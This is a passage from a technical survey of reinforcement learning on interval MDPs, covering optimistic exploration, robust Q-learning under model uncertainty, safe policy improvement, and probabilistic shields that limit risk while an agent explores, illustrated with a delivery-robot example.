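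In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid with holes to reach a goal, which gives a reward of 1. Each move goes in the intended direction or in either perpendicular direction, with probability 1/3 each. BUMEX is given the rewards, which transitions are impossible, and an interval from 0 to 1 for the probability of every other transition. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. The designer knows the physics except for a mass, computes the transition probabilities for a range of possible masses, and uses the lowest and highest value of each probability as its bounds.

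In both problems BUMEX converged faster and more consistently than the other methods, and the version with data was fastest. The improvement from data was smaller in Cartpole, which van Hulst and colleagues attribute to the larger number of states. They left UCRL2 out of the Cartpole comparison because it performed poorly. The third test, Taxi, is a deterministic grid in which the agent picks up and drops off passengers. BUMEX was given the layout but not the walls or rewards. The results were similar.

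The Frozen Lake result is hard to attribute to the exploration rule. If the reward belongs to the goal cell, the bounds follow directly from the published model set. Each move can go in three directions, and from any cell at most one of them leads to the goal. The model set allows any of the three to have probability 1, so in the worst case the agent never reaches the goal, and the lower bound is 0 in every cell except the goal. In the optimistic model, the agent always moves in the best of the three directions, so the upper bound depends only on the length of the shortest path to the goal.

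With all lower bounds at 0, the expected improvement is $\overline Q(s,a)/2$. An action's weight falls by 5% for each extra step to the goal, because the discount factor is 0.95. Weights within a cell hardly differ, since each action can move the agent in three of the four directions. On the standard 4×4 map, at least three of the four actions in every cell share the highest weight, and the remaining one has at least 90% of it. The least favoured action therefore gets 23% of the exploration, compared with 25% under uniform choice. The rule prunes no actions on this map, and weighting by the probability of improvement instead would make exploration exactly uniform.

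If exploration is almost uniform, the gain over $\epsilon$-greedy learning probably comes from something other than the exploration rule. A Q-table that starts between the bounds may already contain higher values for cells closer to the goal, while a table of zeros gives the agent no direction until it first reaches the goal by chance. In the version with data, recomputing the bounds amounts to planning with a learned model, and BUMEX then moves the Q-values into the new range. Giving $\epsilon$-greedy learning the same starting table would show how much the exploration rule contributes. The paper doesn't report this comparison, or one in which UCRL2 is also given the map.

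Cartpole is a better test of the rule because its intervals are more informative, but they are also less certain to contain the true probabilities. The designer divides the continuous positions and speeds into cells, and the transition probabilities between cells depend on where within a cell the pole tends to be, as they do for merged states. The true mass may also lie between the values the designer tried.

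None of the convergence theorems applies exactly to these runs. The step sizes are constant at 0.03 or 0.05, but the theorem for Q-learning requires the sum of their squares to be finite.

### Optimism with function approximation

All these methods store a separate value for each state and action. Problems with images or continuous measurements need a function, such as a neural network, that estimates values for states the agent has never visited. Van Hulst and colleagues warn that, with such a function, optimistic updates can diverge or make learning unstable because they overestimate values.

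Taking a maximum over noisy estimates favours those that are too high. If ten actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.5 on average. The optimistic update takes a maximum over actions and another over transition probabilities, then uses the result in the next round. When values are stored in a table, the update is a contraction, which limits how far such errors can grow. Fitting a function to the values instead spreads the errors to other states, and the update followed by fitting may no longer be a contraction.

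Van Hulst and colleagues leave continuous states and actions to future work and suggest dividing them into a finite grid. A finer grid gives a better approximation, but the computation grows with the number of cells. If each of six measurements is divided into ten intervals, the grid has a million cells.

### Efficient exploration can be unsafe

The guarantees for optimistic learners limit lost reward or the number of poor decisions, and an irreversible accident may add little to either. MBIE's bound compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Once the robot is lying in the stairwell, every policy is worth 0, so any action is optimal. A robot that falls on its first run therefore makes at most one bad decision by this measure. Strehl and Littman explain that a discounted learner can't recover from early mistakes, which are unavoidable in an unknown environment,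 so a criterion based on the initial state would be impossible to meet. Jaksch and colleagues' bound depends on the diameter, which is infinite if the robot can't leave the stairwell. The theorems of van Hulst and colleagues assume infinitely many visits to every state, including the stairwell. Such visits do no harm in a simulator that restarts after each fall.

Suppose the robot is replaced after each fall and the true fall probability is 0.15. If the other bounds stay the same, the optimistic agent gives up the short route only when its lower bound on the fall probability exceeds about 0.09. This takes about 520 runs and 78 falls with 95% Hoeffding intervals, but about 120 runs and 18 falls with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

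A designer can add a penalty for falling, but optimism weakens its effect. The best model in the robot's set has a fall probability of 0.03, so the agent avoids the corridor from the start only if the penalty is above about 20, twice the reward for a delivery. If the interval for a fall began at 0, no penalty would prevent the first run, because the robot would never fall in the optimistic model.

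## Learning policies that maximise the worst case

A learner that acts on the lower bounds gives up some possible reward in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. The delivery robot, for example, takes the long route, whose value is certain to be 8.10. The learner can find such a robust policy either by estimating an interval for every transition and solving the resulting interval MDP, or by keeping only a table of Q-values and updating them from samples so that they converge to the lower bounds.

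### Estimating the intervals first

The first way is to compute intervals from counts and run pessimistic value iteration on them, using the methods from earlier sections. If the intervals contain the true MDP, the robust policy loses at most $\overline V(s)-\underline V(s)$ compared with the best policy for that MDP. At the dock, this bound is 0.57.

Counting transitions takes a lot of memory. With 10,000 states and ten actions, a Q-table has 100,000 entries, but there are up to a billion transitions to count.

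In much of robust reinforcement learning, the agent trains in a simulator and then acts in the real world. More samples give better estimates of the simulator's probabilities, but they don't bring those probabilities closer to the real ones. The designer therefore fixes the size of the uncertainty set in advance and uses the samples only to estimate its centre. If the designer knew both ends of every interval, the pessimistic update wouldn't need sampled transitions, because the worst-case probabilities would depend only on the bounds and the current values.

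### Why one sampled transition is not enough

Ordinary Q-learning can replace the sum over next states with a single sampled next state because the resulting estimate is correct on average. But a single sample usually gives a biased estimate of the worst-case expected value, which is a minimum over the allowed transition probabilities.

Suppose an action leads to an outcome worth 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to one worth 0, and nature may change these probabilities by up to 0.2. The true worst-case value is 0.3. A learner that sees one transition estimates the success probability as either 1 or 0. Nature can lower an estimate of 1 to 0.8 but can't lower an estimate of 0, so the learner's worst-case estimate averages 0.4, which is too high.

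The error can't go the other way if nature may choose any distribution within a fixed distance of the sampled one and the distance is convex, as the usual ones are. The average of nature's worst replies to each possible sample then lies within the permitted distance of the true distribution, so nature could also have chosen it there. The true worst case is therefore at most the average of the estimates. A learner that ignores this bias overestimates what its policy guarantees.

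*Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that for uncertainty sets defined by the Cressie–Read family of divergences, the robust update with one sample is identical to the ordinary update, so it makes no allowance for the worst case.

Larger batches reduce the bias. In the example, ten samples lower it from 0.1 to about 0.001. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) proves that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the set is small compared with the smallest transition and reward probabilities. But the constants are so large that, if the smallest probability is 0.05, the bound exceeds the whole range of values until each action has about 36 million samples.

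Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias by using batches of random size. Let $f$ be nature's minimum computed from a batch of samples. The learner computes $f$ for one sample and draws a random level $N$, which equals $n$ with probability $g(1-g)^n$. It then collects $2^{N+1}$ samples, computes $f$ for the whole batch, subtracts the average of $f$ over its two halves, and divides the difference by the probability of drawing $N$. The learner adds this correction to the one-sample estimate. On average, the correction equals the difference between the one-sample estimate and the true minimum. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) builds a Q-learning algorithm on this estimator. According to the review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Q-learning of this kind converges to the optimal robust values.

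With $g=0.6$, a batch contains six samples on average but can be arbitrarily large. The learner also needs a simulator that can repeat the same action in the same state, which a robot moving through a building can't do.

### Robust Q-learning from single transitions

Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch*, avoid batches by separating nature's changes from the unknown probabilities. They assume that nature adds a change $x$ to the simulator's distribution $p$, and that $x$ comes from a known set $U$. Nature's minimum is then

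$$\min_{x\in U}\,(p+x)\cdot V \;=\; p\cdot V+\min_{x\in U}\,x\cdot V.$$

One sample estimates the first term without bias, and the second doesn't depend on $p$. Written for rewards instead of costs, their update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma V(s')+\gamma\min_{x\in \widehat U}x\cdot V\Big),$$

where $V(s')$ is the largest Q-value in the sampled next state. The set $\widehat U$ replaces $U$ because the learner doesn't know how close $p$ is to 0 or 1. It may contain changes that would make a probability negative or greater than 1. In the example above, the estimate after a failure becomes $-0.2$ instead of 0, and the average is 0.3, as it should be. But if the success probability were 0.1, the method would converge to a worst case of $-0.1$, although the true one is 0.

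Let $\beta$ be the largest total distance between a change in $\widehat U$ and the nearest permitted one. With the usual step sizes, and if the learner keeps updating every state-action pair, the Q-values converge when $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$. Their error is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}$$

times the largest optimal robust Q-value. When no probability is close enough to 0 or 1 for the limits to matter, $\beta=0$ and the result is exact. Otherwise the condition is strict. Suppose an action has two possible next states and always leads to the first. If nature's changes go up to 0.005, then $\beta=0.01$, and for $\gamma=0.9$ the error is at most 10%. If they go up to 0.05, then $\beta=0.1$ and the bound is 900%.

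Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use a set that never produces invalid probabilities. Nature replaces a fixed share $R$ of the simulator's distribution with any distribution it likes. It always chooses the worst state, so the update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\,\min_{t}V(t)\Big).$$

This is linear in $p$, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate. Wang and Zou prove that the algorithm converges to the optimal robust Q-function with probability 1 under the usual step-size conditions, for any discount factor below 1. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep visiting every state-action pair.

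### Which sets these methods cover

| Set | What nature may do | Relation to intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of changes | Add any change from a known set to $p$ | Equivalent if the set limits each probability separately, with fixed widths |
| $R$-contamination | Replace a share $R$ of $p$ | Lower bounds $(1-R)\,p(s')$, no separate upper bounds |
| Total variation | Move a probability of up to $\sigma$ | Limits only the total change |

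Roy and colleagues give ellipsoids and $L_1$ balls as examples, but their proof also works for intervals of fixed width around the simulator's probabilities. It doesn't cover intervals computed from counts, whose widths change as data arrive.

Contamination sets are unusual interval sets because nature can move the share $R$ to any state in the model, even one that the action can't reach. Suppose the robot's simulator has a fall probability of 0.05 on the short route, and $R=0.1$. Nature can then send the robot into the stairwell from the carpet as well. The long route has one more step on which this can happen, so its value drops to 6.56, while the short route is worth 7.49. The robust policy therefore takes the short route through the slippery corridor, whereas it takes the detour under the designer's intervals, in which the carpet is safe.

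At the solution, $\min_t V(t)$ is a constant, so the last term adds the same amount to every reward and doesn't affect the choice of action. Without that term, the equation is an ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. If $R$ is the same everywhere, the robust policy is therefore the ordinary optimal policy for a lower discount factor, here 0.81. In Wang and Zou's experiments, robust Q-learning earned much more than ordinary Q-learning after training on an inaccurate model. Once both methods have converged, lowering the discount factor of ordinary Q-learning should give the same benefit.

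Every contamination set lies inside the total-variation set with $\sigma=R$. The total-variation set is therefore more conservative, since nature has more choices in the larger set. Wang and Zou conclude that it is less conservative, which is incorrect.

### How many samples robust Q-learning needs

*Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) extends single-transition learning to total-variation sets. In such a set, nature moves probability from the best next states to the worst. The learner imitates this by changing some of its samples. Suppose $\sigma=0.1$ and three next states have values of 10, 4 and 0 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Nature moves 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value from 5.2 to 4.2. The learner gets the same average if it treats a quarter of its arrivals in the best state as arrivals in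 the worst. It has to estimate which samples to redirect, and it does so using values from an earlier stage of learning, so that its current estimates don't influence the choice.

Their method needs memory proportional only to the number of state-action pairs. The table gives the number of samples that suffice to bring every Q-value within $\varepsilon$ of its optimal robust value, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\mu$ is the smallest long-run share of time that the agent spends on any state-action pair. The last column assumes 100 equally frequent pairs, $\gamma=0.9$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

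| Method | Data | Main term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zou, contamination | One trajectory | $\dfrac{1}{\mu\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$ | 40 million |
| Jiao and Li, total variation | One trajectory | $\dfrac{1}{\mu\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}$ | 4 million |
| Robust value iteration, total variation | Simulator | $\dfrac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}}$ | 400,000 |

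Both trajectory methods also need on the order of $t_{\mathrm{mix}}/(\mu(1-\gamma))$ samples, where $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the time until the distribution over states depends little on the starting state. The value-iteration result, which Jiao and Li take from earlier work, matches the best possible rate, but the method must store the transition model. Jiao and Li's rate is worse than the best possible by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. That factor is unavoidable for ordinary Q-learning, and they expect the same for the robust version but don't prove it.

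Learning a robust policy can take fewer samples than learning an ordinary optimal policy. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the main term in Jiao and Li's sample bound is 50 times smaller than the corresponding term for ordinary Q-learning. From any state, nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, which limits how much better one state can be than another. With rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of two states differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$, which is about 2 here, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100.

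These rates assume that a fixed policy collects the data and visits every state-action pair regularly, so they don't cover how a learner should explore. Robust learning makes exploration harder in one respect, because the simulator may never visit the worst state, and the learner then has no data on the state that determines its worst case.

### When function approximation breaks the contraction

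When there are too many states for a table, a learner can approximate the values by a weighted sum of features. After each Bellman update, it fits the weights to the new values, usually by least squares, with states that occur often in the data counting more. This fit projects the new values onto the set of weighted sums of the features. The robust update reduces the largest difference between two value functions, but the projection can increase it again.

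Two states are enough to show this. Suppose all rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, and the learner approximates the values of states 1 and 2 by $w$ and $2w$. From either state, the simulator moves to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1. Nature may raise the second probability to 0.4. If $w$ is negative, state 2 looks worse, so nature does exactly that. The update then gives both states the value $0.9\times1.4\,w=1.26\,w$, and the least-squares fit gives

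$$w\leftarrow\frac{0.9\times1+0.1\times2}{0.9\times1^2+0.1\times2^2}\times1.26\,w\approx1.066\,w.$$

Starting from $w=-1$, the weight is about $-605$ after 100 rounds. The values would have shrunk towards 0 if they had been stored in a table. The weight would also converge to 0 with the simulator's own probabilities, because the factor would be 0.84.

Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that restores the contraction for evaluating a fixed policy. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution that generates the data. For some $\beta<1$, every next state $s'$ and every distribution $p$ that nature may choose must satisfy

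$$\gamma\,p(s')\le\beta\,\hat p(s').$$

For any two value functions $y$ and $z$, the robust updates at a state then differ by at most

$$\gamma\,p\cdot|y-z|\;\le\;\beta\,\hat p\cdot|y-z|,$$

where $p$ is nature's worst reply to one of them. Measure distance by the root of the average squared difference, weighted by how often the process visits each state under $\hat p$. Averaging over $\hat p$ can't increase this distance, and neither can the projection. Together, the update and the fit therefore shrink it by at least the factor $\beta$.

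The condition allows nature to raise a probability by less than 11% of its value when $\gamma=0.9$, and by about 1% when $\gamma=0.99$. Nature must also give zero probability to any transition that never occurs in the data. In the two-state example, nature could raise the probability of 0.1 only to just under 0.111. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the weight in that example converges as long as nature can't raise the probability above about 0.31.

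Tamar and colleagues exempt transitions to terminal states from the condition, because the value of those states is known to be 0. This helps in problems such as deciding when to exercise a financial option, where exercising the option ends the process. The robot's problem still fails the condition, even if the stairwell counts as terminal. The designer's intervals allow the probability of returning to the dock to rise from 0.10 to 0.15, and $0.9\times0.15$ exceeds 0.10. Tamar and colleagues also report that the iteration may diverge if the condition fails at a single state, even when the learner stores that state's value exactly.

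Another remedy is to restrict the approximation. If every fitted value is a weighted average of the values it replaces, as when several states share one entry, the fit can't increase the largest difference. The update then remains a contraction without any condition on nature. Roy and colleagues, and Wang and Zou, instead use gradient methods that reduce a measure of the error in the Bellman equation. They prove convergence to a local minimum or a stationary point, but the values there may still be inaccurate.

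### Following the gradient of the worst case

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in small steps that increase its value. In the robust version, nature first picks the worst probabilities for the current policy, and the learner then takes a step that would improve the policy under those probabilities. Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability $\theta$ each time it is at the dock. Under the worst probabilities in the designer's intervals, the slope of its value at $\theta=0.5$ is $-0.68$, so the robust method lowers $\theta$. With a known fall probability of 0.05, the slope is $+0.31$, so an ordinary gradient method raises $\theta$.

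The worst-case transition probabilities can change abruptly when two next states swap places in the order of their values. The slope of the worst-case value then jumps, which makes convergence harder to prove. Constraints add another difficulty because the probabilities that are worst for the reward may not be worst for the constraint. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) treats this case and extends its method to function approximation. It reports that the method performs better than an earlier one in less computing time, and that its policies satisfy the constraints where those from a robust version of the CRPO algorithm don't.

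### The price of caution

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. The task then succeeds with probability between $0.85^{10}\approx0.20$ and $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$, or $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ if every step is at the midpoint of its interval. If another plan is known to succeed with probability 0.25, the robust policy chooses that plan because 0.25 exceeds the ten-step plan's worst case of 0.20, although the ten-step plan is better over most of the range.

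Whether this is too cautious depends on how the ten probabilities are related, which the designer can't determine from the intervals alone. If one worn gripper affects every step, they may well all be 0.85. If they are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, the overall probability has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so a value near 0.20 is extremely unlikely.

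Splitting the task into steps also wastes data. Hoeffding intervals of this width, at 95% joint confidence, require about 1,200 attempts at each step. With 1,200 complete runs, the same inequality bounds the overall success probability to within 0.04 of the observed frequency. A designer who wants to know how well one existing policy works is better off measuring its results directly. The step-by-step model is useful for evaluating policies that nobody has tried.

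Very wide intervals make the robust policy useless. If every transition probability may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, nature can send the agent to the worst state after any action, so

$$\underline Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{t}\underline V(t).$$

The second term is the same for every action. If rewards come only at the goal, all actions in the other states have the same lower bound, so the robust criterion gives no reason to prefer one. The pessimistic ordering from the section on value bounds would at least break such ties by comparing their upper bounds. If immediate rewards differ, the agent takes the largest one and ignores the consequences. It would accept a reward of 1 for an action that almost always ends in the stairwell, because under its model every other action may end there too.

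### Narrower sets and smaller regrets

More data, sharper confidence bounds and shared parameters all narrow the intervals. Knowing how the transitions are linked can rule out the worst combinations. For example, if at most three of the ten steps can have a success probability below 0.90, the guaranteed overall probability rises from 0.20 to $0.85^3\times0.9^7\approx0.29$, and the ten-step plan is better than the alternative even in the worst case. Such a limit breaks rectangularity, but in this case the planner could restore it by adding the number of weak steps so far to the state, though this makes the model larger.

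The designer can also change the objective to minimising the largest regret. A policy's regret in a given MDP is the value of the best policy for that MDP minus the policy's own value. With the original intervals, the ten-step plan has a regret of at most 0.05 in success probability, which occurs when its true probability is 0.20 and the alternative's is 0.25. The alternative's regret can reach 0.35, so a designer with this objective chooses the ten-step plan.

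The robot's largest regret is 0.57 if it always takes the long route and 0.68 if it always takes the short one. Choosing a route at random once, with a probability of 0.46 for the short route, lowers the largest regret to 0.31. However, the expected value may then be as low as 7.79, rather than the guaranteed 8.10. Regret is also harder to compute in larger models because the best policy changes with the MDP.

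### Improving a trusted policy

Often a policy is already in use, and the main requirement is that a new policy perform no worse. The robust policy may not meet it. If the robot has always taken the short route and the floor is good, switching to the long route lowers its value from 8.67 to 8.10. Safe policy improvement changes a trusted baseline policy $\pi_b$ only where the data show that the change will help.

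Interval methods give a simple rule for this. Interval policy evaluation provides a lower bound $\underline V^{b}$ and an upper bound $\overline V^{b}$ on the baseline's value. The new policy replaces the baseline's action in state $s$ with another action $a$ only if

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}p\cdot\underline V^{b}\;\ge\;\overline V^{b}(s).$$

So in every MDP in the set, taking $a$ once and then following the baseline is at least as good as following the baseline from the start. If a new policy makes such changes in several states, updating the baseline's values with it can't lower any of them, and by monotonicity, neither can repeating the update. The repeated updates converge to the new policy's values, which are therefore at least as high as the baseline's.

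If the intervals jointly contain the true MDP with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability the new policy is at least as good as the baseline from every state. This probability is over the collection of the data, so with $\delta=0.05$, up to 5% of possible data sets may lead to a worse policy, and the guarantee does not limit how much worse. The guarantee also applies to expected reward, so an individual run can still go badly.

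The robot that always takes the short route keeps doing so, because the long route's value of 8.10 is below the baseline's upper bound of 8.67. The inspection described earlier lowers that bound to 8.01, and the robot would then switch to the long route.

The rule can miss real improvements because it compares the new action's worst case with the baseline's best case. Comparing the two policies within the same MDP would be more accurate, but the calculation is harder because both policies must then face the same transition probabilities. A designer can also let each change fall short of the rule by up to $\eta$, for a total loss of at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. For $\eta=0.01$, this bound is 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1 at $\gamma=0.99$.

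Data collected by the baseline policy alone often don't justify changing it, because they don't narrow the intervals for actions it never takes. The baseline must occasionally take other actions, or the designer must get data on them elsewhere.

Peng (2026), in *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs*, describes recent extensions of safe policy improvement to partial observability, large planning problems and learned models. Peng's own work addresses a later step, in which an organisation can change the baseline policy in only a few states. An optimiser proposes a policy that mixes old and new actions in many states, and an algorithm rounds it to a few complete changes. A bound on the reward lost in rounding can certify, before the rounding, that the result will beat the baseline. The bound certified an improvement in 103 of 139 test problems, although the final policy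 beat the baseline in all 139. Peng assumes a known MDP, so the certificate doesn't cover errors in the transition probabilities.

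## Keeping a learner safe while it explores

A policy can be safe at the end of training even if the learner had many accidents on the way. The optimistic robot in the earlier example gave up the slippery corridor after 18 falls and then kept to a route where it can't fall. Safety during learning is a separate requirement. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) aim for a safe final policy, a high reward and few accidents in training. The last goal conflicts with the other two, because a cautious learner may never discover a safer or faster route.

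### How a shield works on an interval MDP

A shield is a filter between the learner and its environment. The learner may use any algorithm, and the shield removes the actions it judges too risky. Classical shields remove every action that has any chance of leading to an unsafe state, which on a slippery floor may be nearly all of them. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk $\theta$, but it needs transition probabilities to compute that risk. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take these from an interval MDP learned from a fixed set of data. Brorholt and colleagues use the same construction while the learner is still collecting data:

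1. Mark the unsafe states, such as the stairwell, and give them a risk of 1. Give all other states an initial risk of 0.
2. Compute the worst-case risk within $k$ steps for $k=1,2,\dots,h$. For a safe state $s$ and an action $a$, it is
$$U_k(s,a)=\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,U_{k-1}(s'),$$
where $U_{k-1}(s')$ is the risk of the safest action in $s'$.
3. Block every action with $U_h(s,a)>\theta$.
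4. Let the learner choose among the remaining actions, and record what happens.
5. From time to time, compute new intervals from the data and repeat the procedure.

Nature's choice in step 2 again takes only sorting, with as much probability as possible going to the riskiest next states. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the robot has three ways to leave a room:

| Action | Chance of falling at once | Worst-case risk afterwards | Worst-case total | Shield |
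|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide corridor | 0 to 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | Allows |
| Ramp | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.069 | Blocks |
| Shortcut | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Blocks |

The ramp's immediate risk is below the limit, but the ramp ends on a ledge where even the safest move may fail with probability 0.03. If later data narrow the shortcut's interval to [0.02, 0.045], the next shield will allow it.

When no action meets the limit, the shield allows every action whose worst-case risk is within a margin $\kappa$ of the lowest. If the wide corridor were closed and $\kappa$ were 0.01, the robot could take only the ramp.

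### Small risks over many steps

A risk of 0.001 per step seems small, but over 1,000 steps it becomes

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

To keep the total risk below 5%, the risk per step must be no more than about 0.00005. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58,400 trials without a failure.

Looking $h$ steps ahead doesn't solve the problem, because step 2 assumes that the learner will act as safely as possible from then on. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions, each with a shortcut that fails with probability 0.05 and a safe detour. With a limit of 0.05, the shield allows the first shortcut because the robot could take detours afterwards. It allows the second for the same reason, since it doesn't count the risk already taken. A robot that takes all 20 shortcuts fails with probability 0.64.

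A shield with memory can do better, but no shield of the usual kind can enforce a limit on total risk and also leave every safe policy alone. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this with a small example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. A coin toss sends the robot into one of two corridors, and in each it can choose between a safe action and one that certainly ends in a fall. The limit on the risk of a fall is 0.5, so a policy that falls in only one corridor meets it, whichever corridor that is. But the shield's decision depends only on the corridor the robot is in. To leave both of these policies alone, it must permit the fall in either corridor, and it then also permits a policy that falls every time.

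Heck and colleagues propose several compromises for MDPs with known probabilities. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about branches it can't observe, so it is safe, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that a classical shield permits. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on those branches and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third kind starts from a safe shield and adds permitted histories until any further addition would break the limit. It is safe and much less restrictive, but it can require a large log of past behaviour.

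*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by making the learner commit in advance. The learner has a risk budget, and with each action it must assign a budget to every possible next state. The worst-case average of these budgets may not exceed the current one, and each must be at least the lowest risk the learner can guarantee from that state. In the coin example, the learner has to decide before the toss which corridor gets a budget of 1 and which gets 0.

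With a total budget of 0.10, the robot may take the shortcut at the first junction. A fall uses a budget of 1, so the budget $v$ after a safe passage must satisfy $0.05+0.95\,v\le 0.10$, which gives $v\le 0.053$. This allows one more shortcut, which leaves a budget below 0.003, so the robot must then take detours. The two shortcuts have a total risk of 0.0975. If the risk of a shortcut were an interval, the shield would use the upper end of the interval.

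Given a set of possible transition probabilities, this shield allows exactly the policies that meet the limit in the worst case. If the intervals come from data, the limit holds in the true MDP with the same confidence as the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built on single-number estimates can violate the limit. With their own shields, the learner stayed within the limit and earned more reward as the number of samples grew. Building the first shield requires earlier data or a simulator.

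### A blocked action that never gets tested

Suppose an action fails irreversibly with a probability between 0.01 and 0.2, the limit is 0.05, and the learner has a harmless alternative. The shield blocks the action because its worst-case risk, 0.2, exceeds the limit. The learner then collects no data about the action, so its interval stays the same and every later shield blocks it too, even if the true risk is only 0.01. This happens because, as Brorholt and colleagues describe, the shield doesn't distinguish an action that is known to be risky from one whose estimate is still too coarse.

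Testing the action directly is expensive. After 59 attempts without a failure, the learner could be 95% confident that the risk is below 0.05. But even at a true risk of 0.01, at least one of those attempts fails with probability 0.45. There are several ways out:

| Remedy | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Use records of earlier runs or a simulator | They behave like the real system, and they include the blocked action |
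| Try blocked actions at random now and then | Some failures are affordable |
| Block an action only if its lower bound exceeds the limit | Some failures are affordable, possibly many |
| Allow a small risk budget in each run | Each run starts with a fresh budget and a working robot |
| Practise a similar action where failure is harmless | The designer knows how much the two actions can differ |
| Inspect the place or measure it from a distance | The inspection is reliable |
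| Make the failure reversible, for instance with a safety net | The rescue works |
| Raise the limit | The higher risk is acceptable |

An optimistic shield blocks an action only when the lower bound on its risk exceeds the limit. It allows the action at once, because the lower bound of 0.01 is below the limit. If the true risk is 0.2, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound typically rises above the limit after about 20 attempts and four failures.

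The budget works because a learner can choose at random. If in each run it takes the action once with probability 0.25, the worst-case risk per run is $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, which equals the limit. It needs about 236 runs to make 59 attempts. If the true risk is 0.01, the expected number of failures is still 0.6, the same as in direct testing, but no run exceeds its risk limit.

Practising elsewhere avoids these failures but takes more attempts. If the designer knows that the two failure probabilities differ by at most 0.02, they have to show that the failure probability where the learner practises is below 0.03, which takes 99 attempts without a failure.

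### Exploring outside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues choose the second remedy. Their learner uses $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learning with $\epsilon=0.05$. It draws its random actions from all available ones, including those the shield would block, so an average of five actions per 100-step episode bypass the shield. Otherwise, the learner takes the best action that the shield allows.

The designer is assumed to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The experiments used single-number estimates, Hoeffding intervals and, by default, the intervals from robust anytime learning. Only the Hoeffding intervals come with a statistical guarantee for finite data. That guarantee doesn't cap the number of accidents in training, because the random actions bypass the shield, the fallback can exceed the limit and the shield doesn't account for risks already taken.

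The experiments cover five environments, four of which the team built for this purpose. In "antlion", for example, an ant has to walk around a predator and may slip towards it. In "gravity", the learner visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later ones are more dangerous. The shield looks 100 steps ahead with a limit of 5%. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 repetitions, for different intervals between updates of the shield:

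| Environment | Every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

Without a shield, the learner earned a reward of 9.57 in crossroads, with 40.1% of episodes unsafe, and 30.35 in gravity, with 99.2% unsafe, even though it was penalized for each accident. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it earned 19.86 in gravity at a risk of 4.5%. With the learned shield, the risk was similar but the reward was less than half as large. In most environments, the learner had about the same number of accidents during training with either shield.

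The aircraft result exceeds the 5% limit. The shield mostly used its fallback there, which favours familiar actions. For example, if a well-known route has a risk between 7% and 9% and an unexplored one has a risk between 1% and 20%, both worst cases exceed the limit, and the fallback allows only the well-known route because its worst case is lower. The unexplored route may be much safer, but the shield keeps the learner away from it. Brorholt and colleagues say this is why a pessimistic shield doesn't always lead to a safer policy.

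Random actions outside the shield made little difference in some environments. But in antlion and gravity, a learner that explored only within the shield stopped trying new actions once it had one permitted route, and missed better routes.

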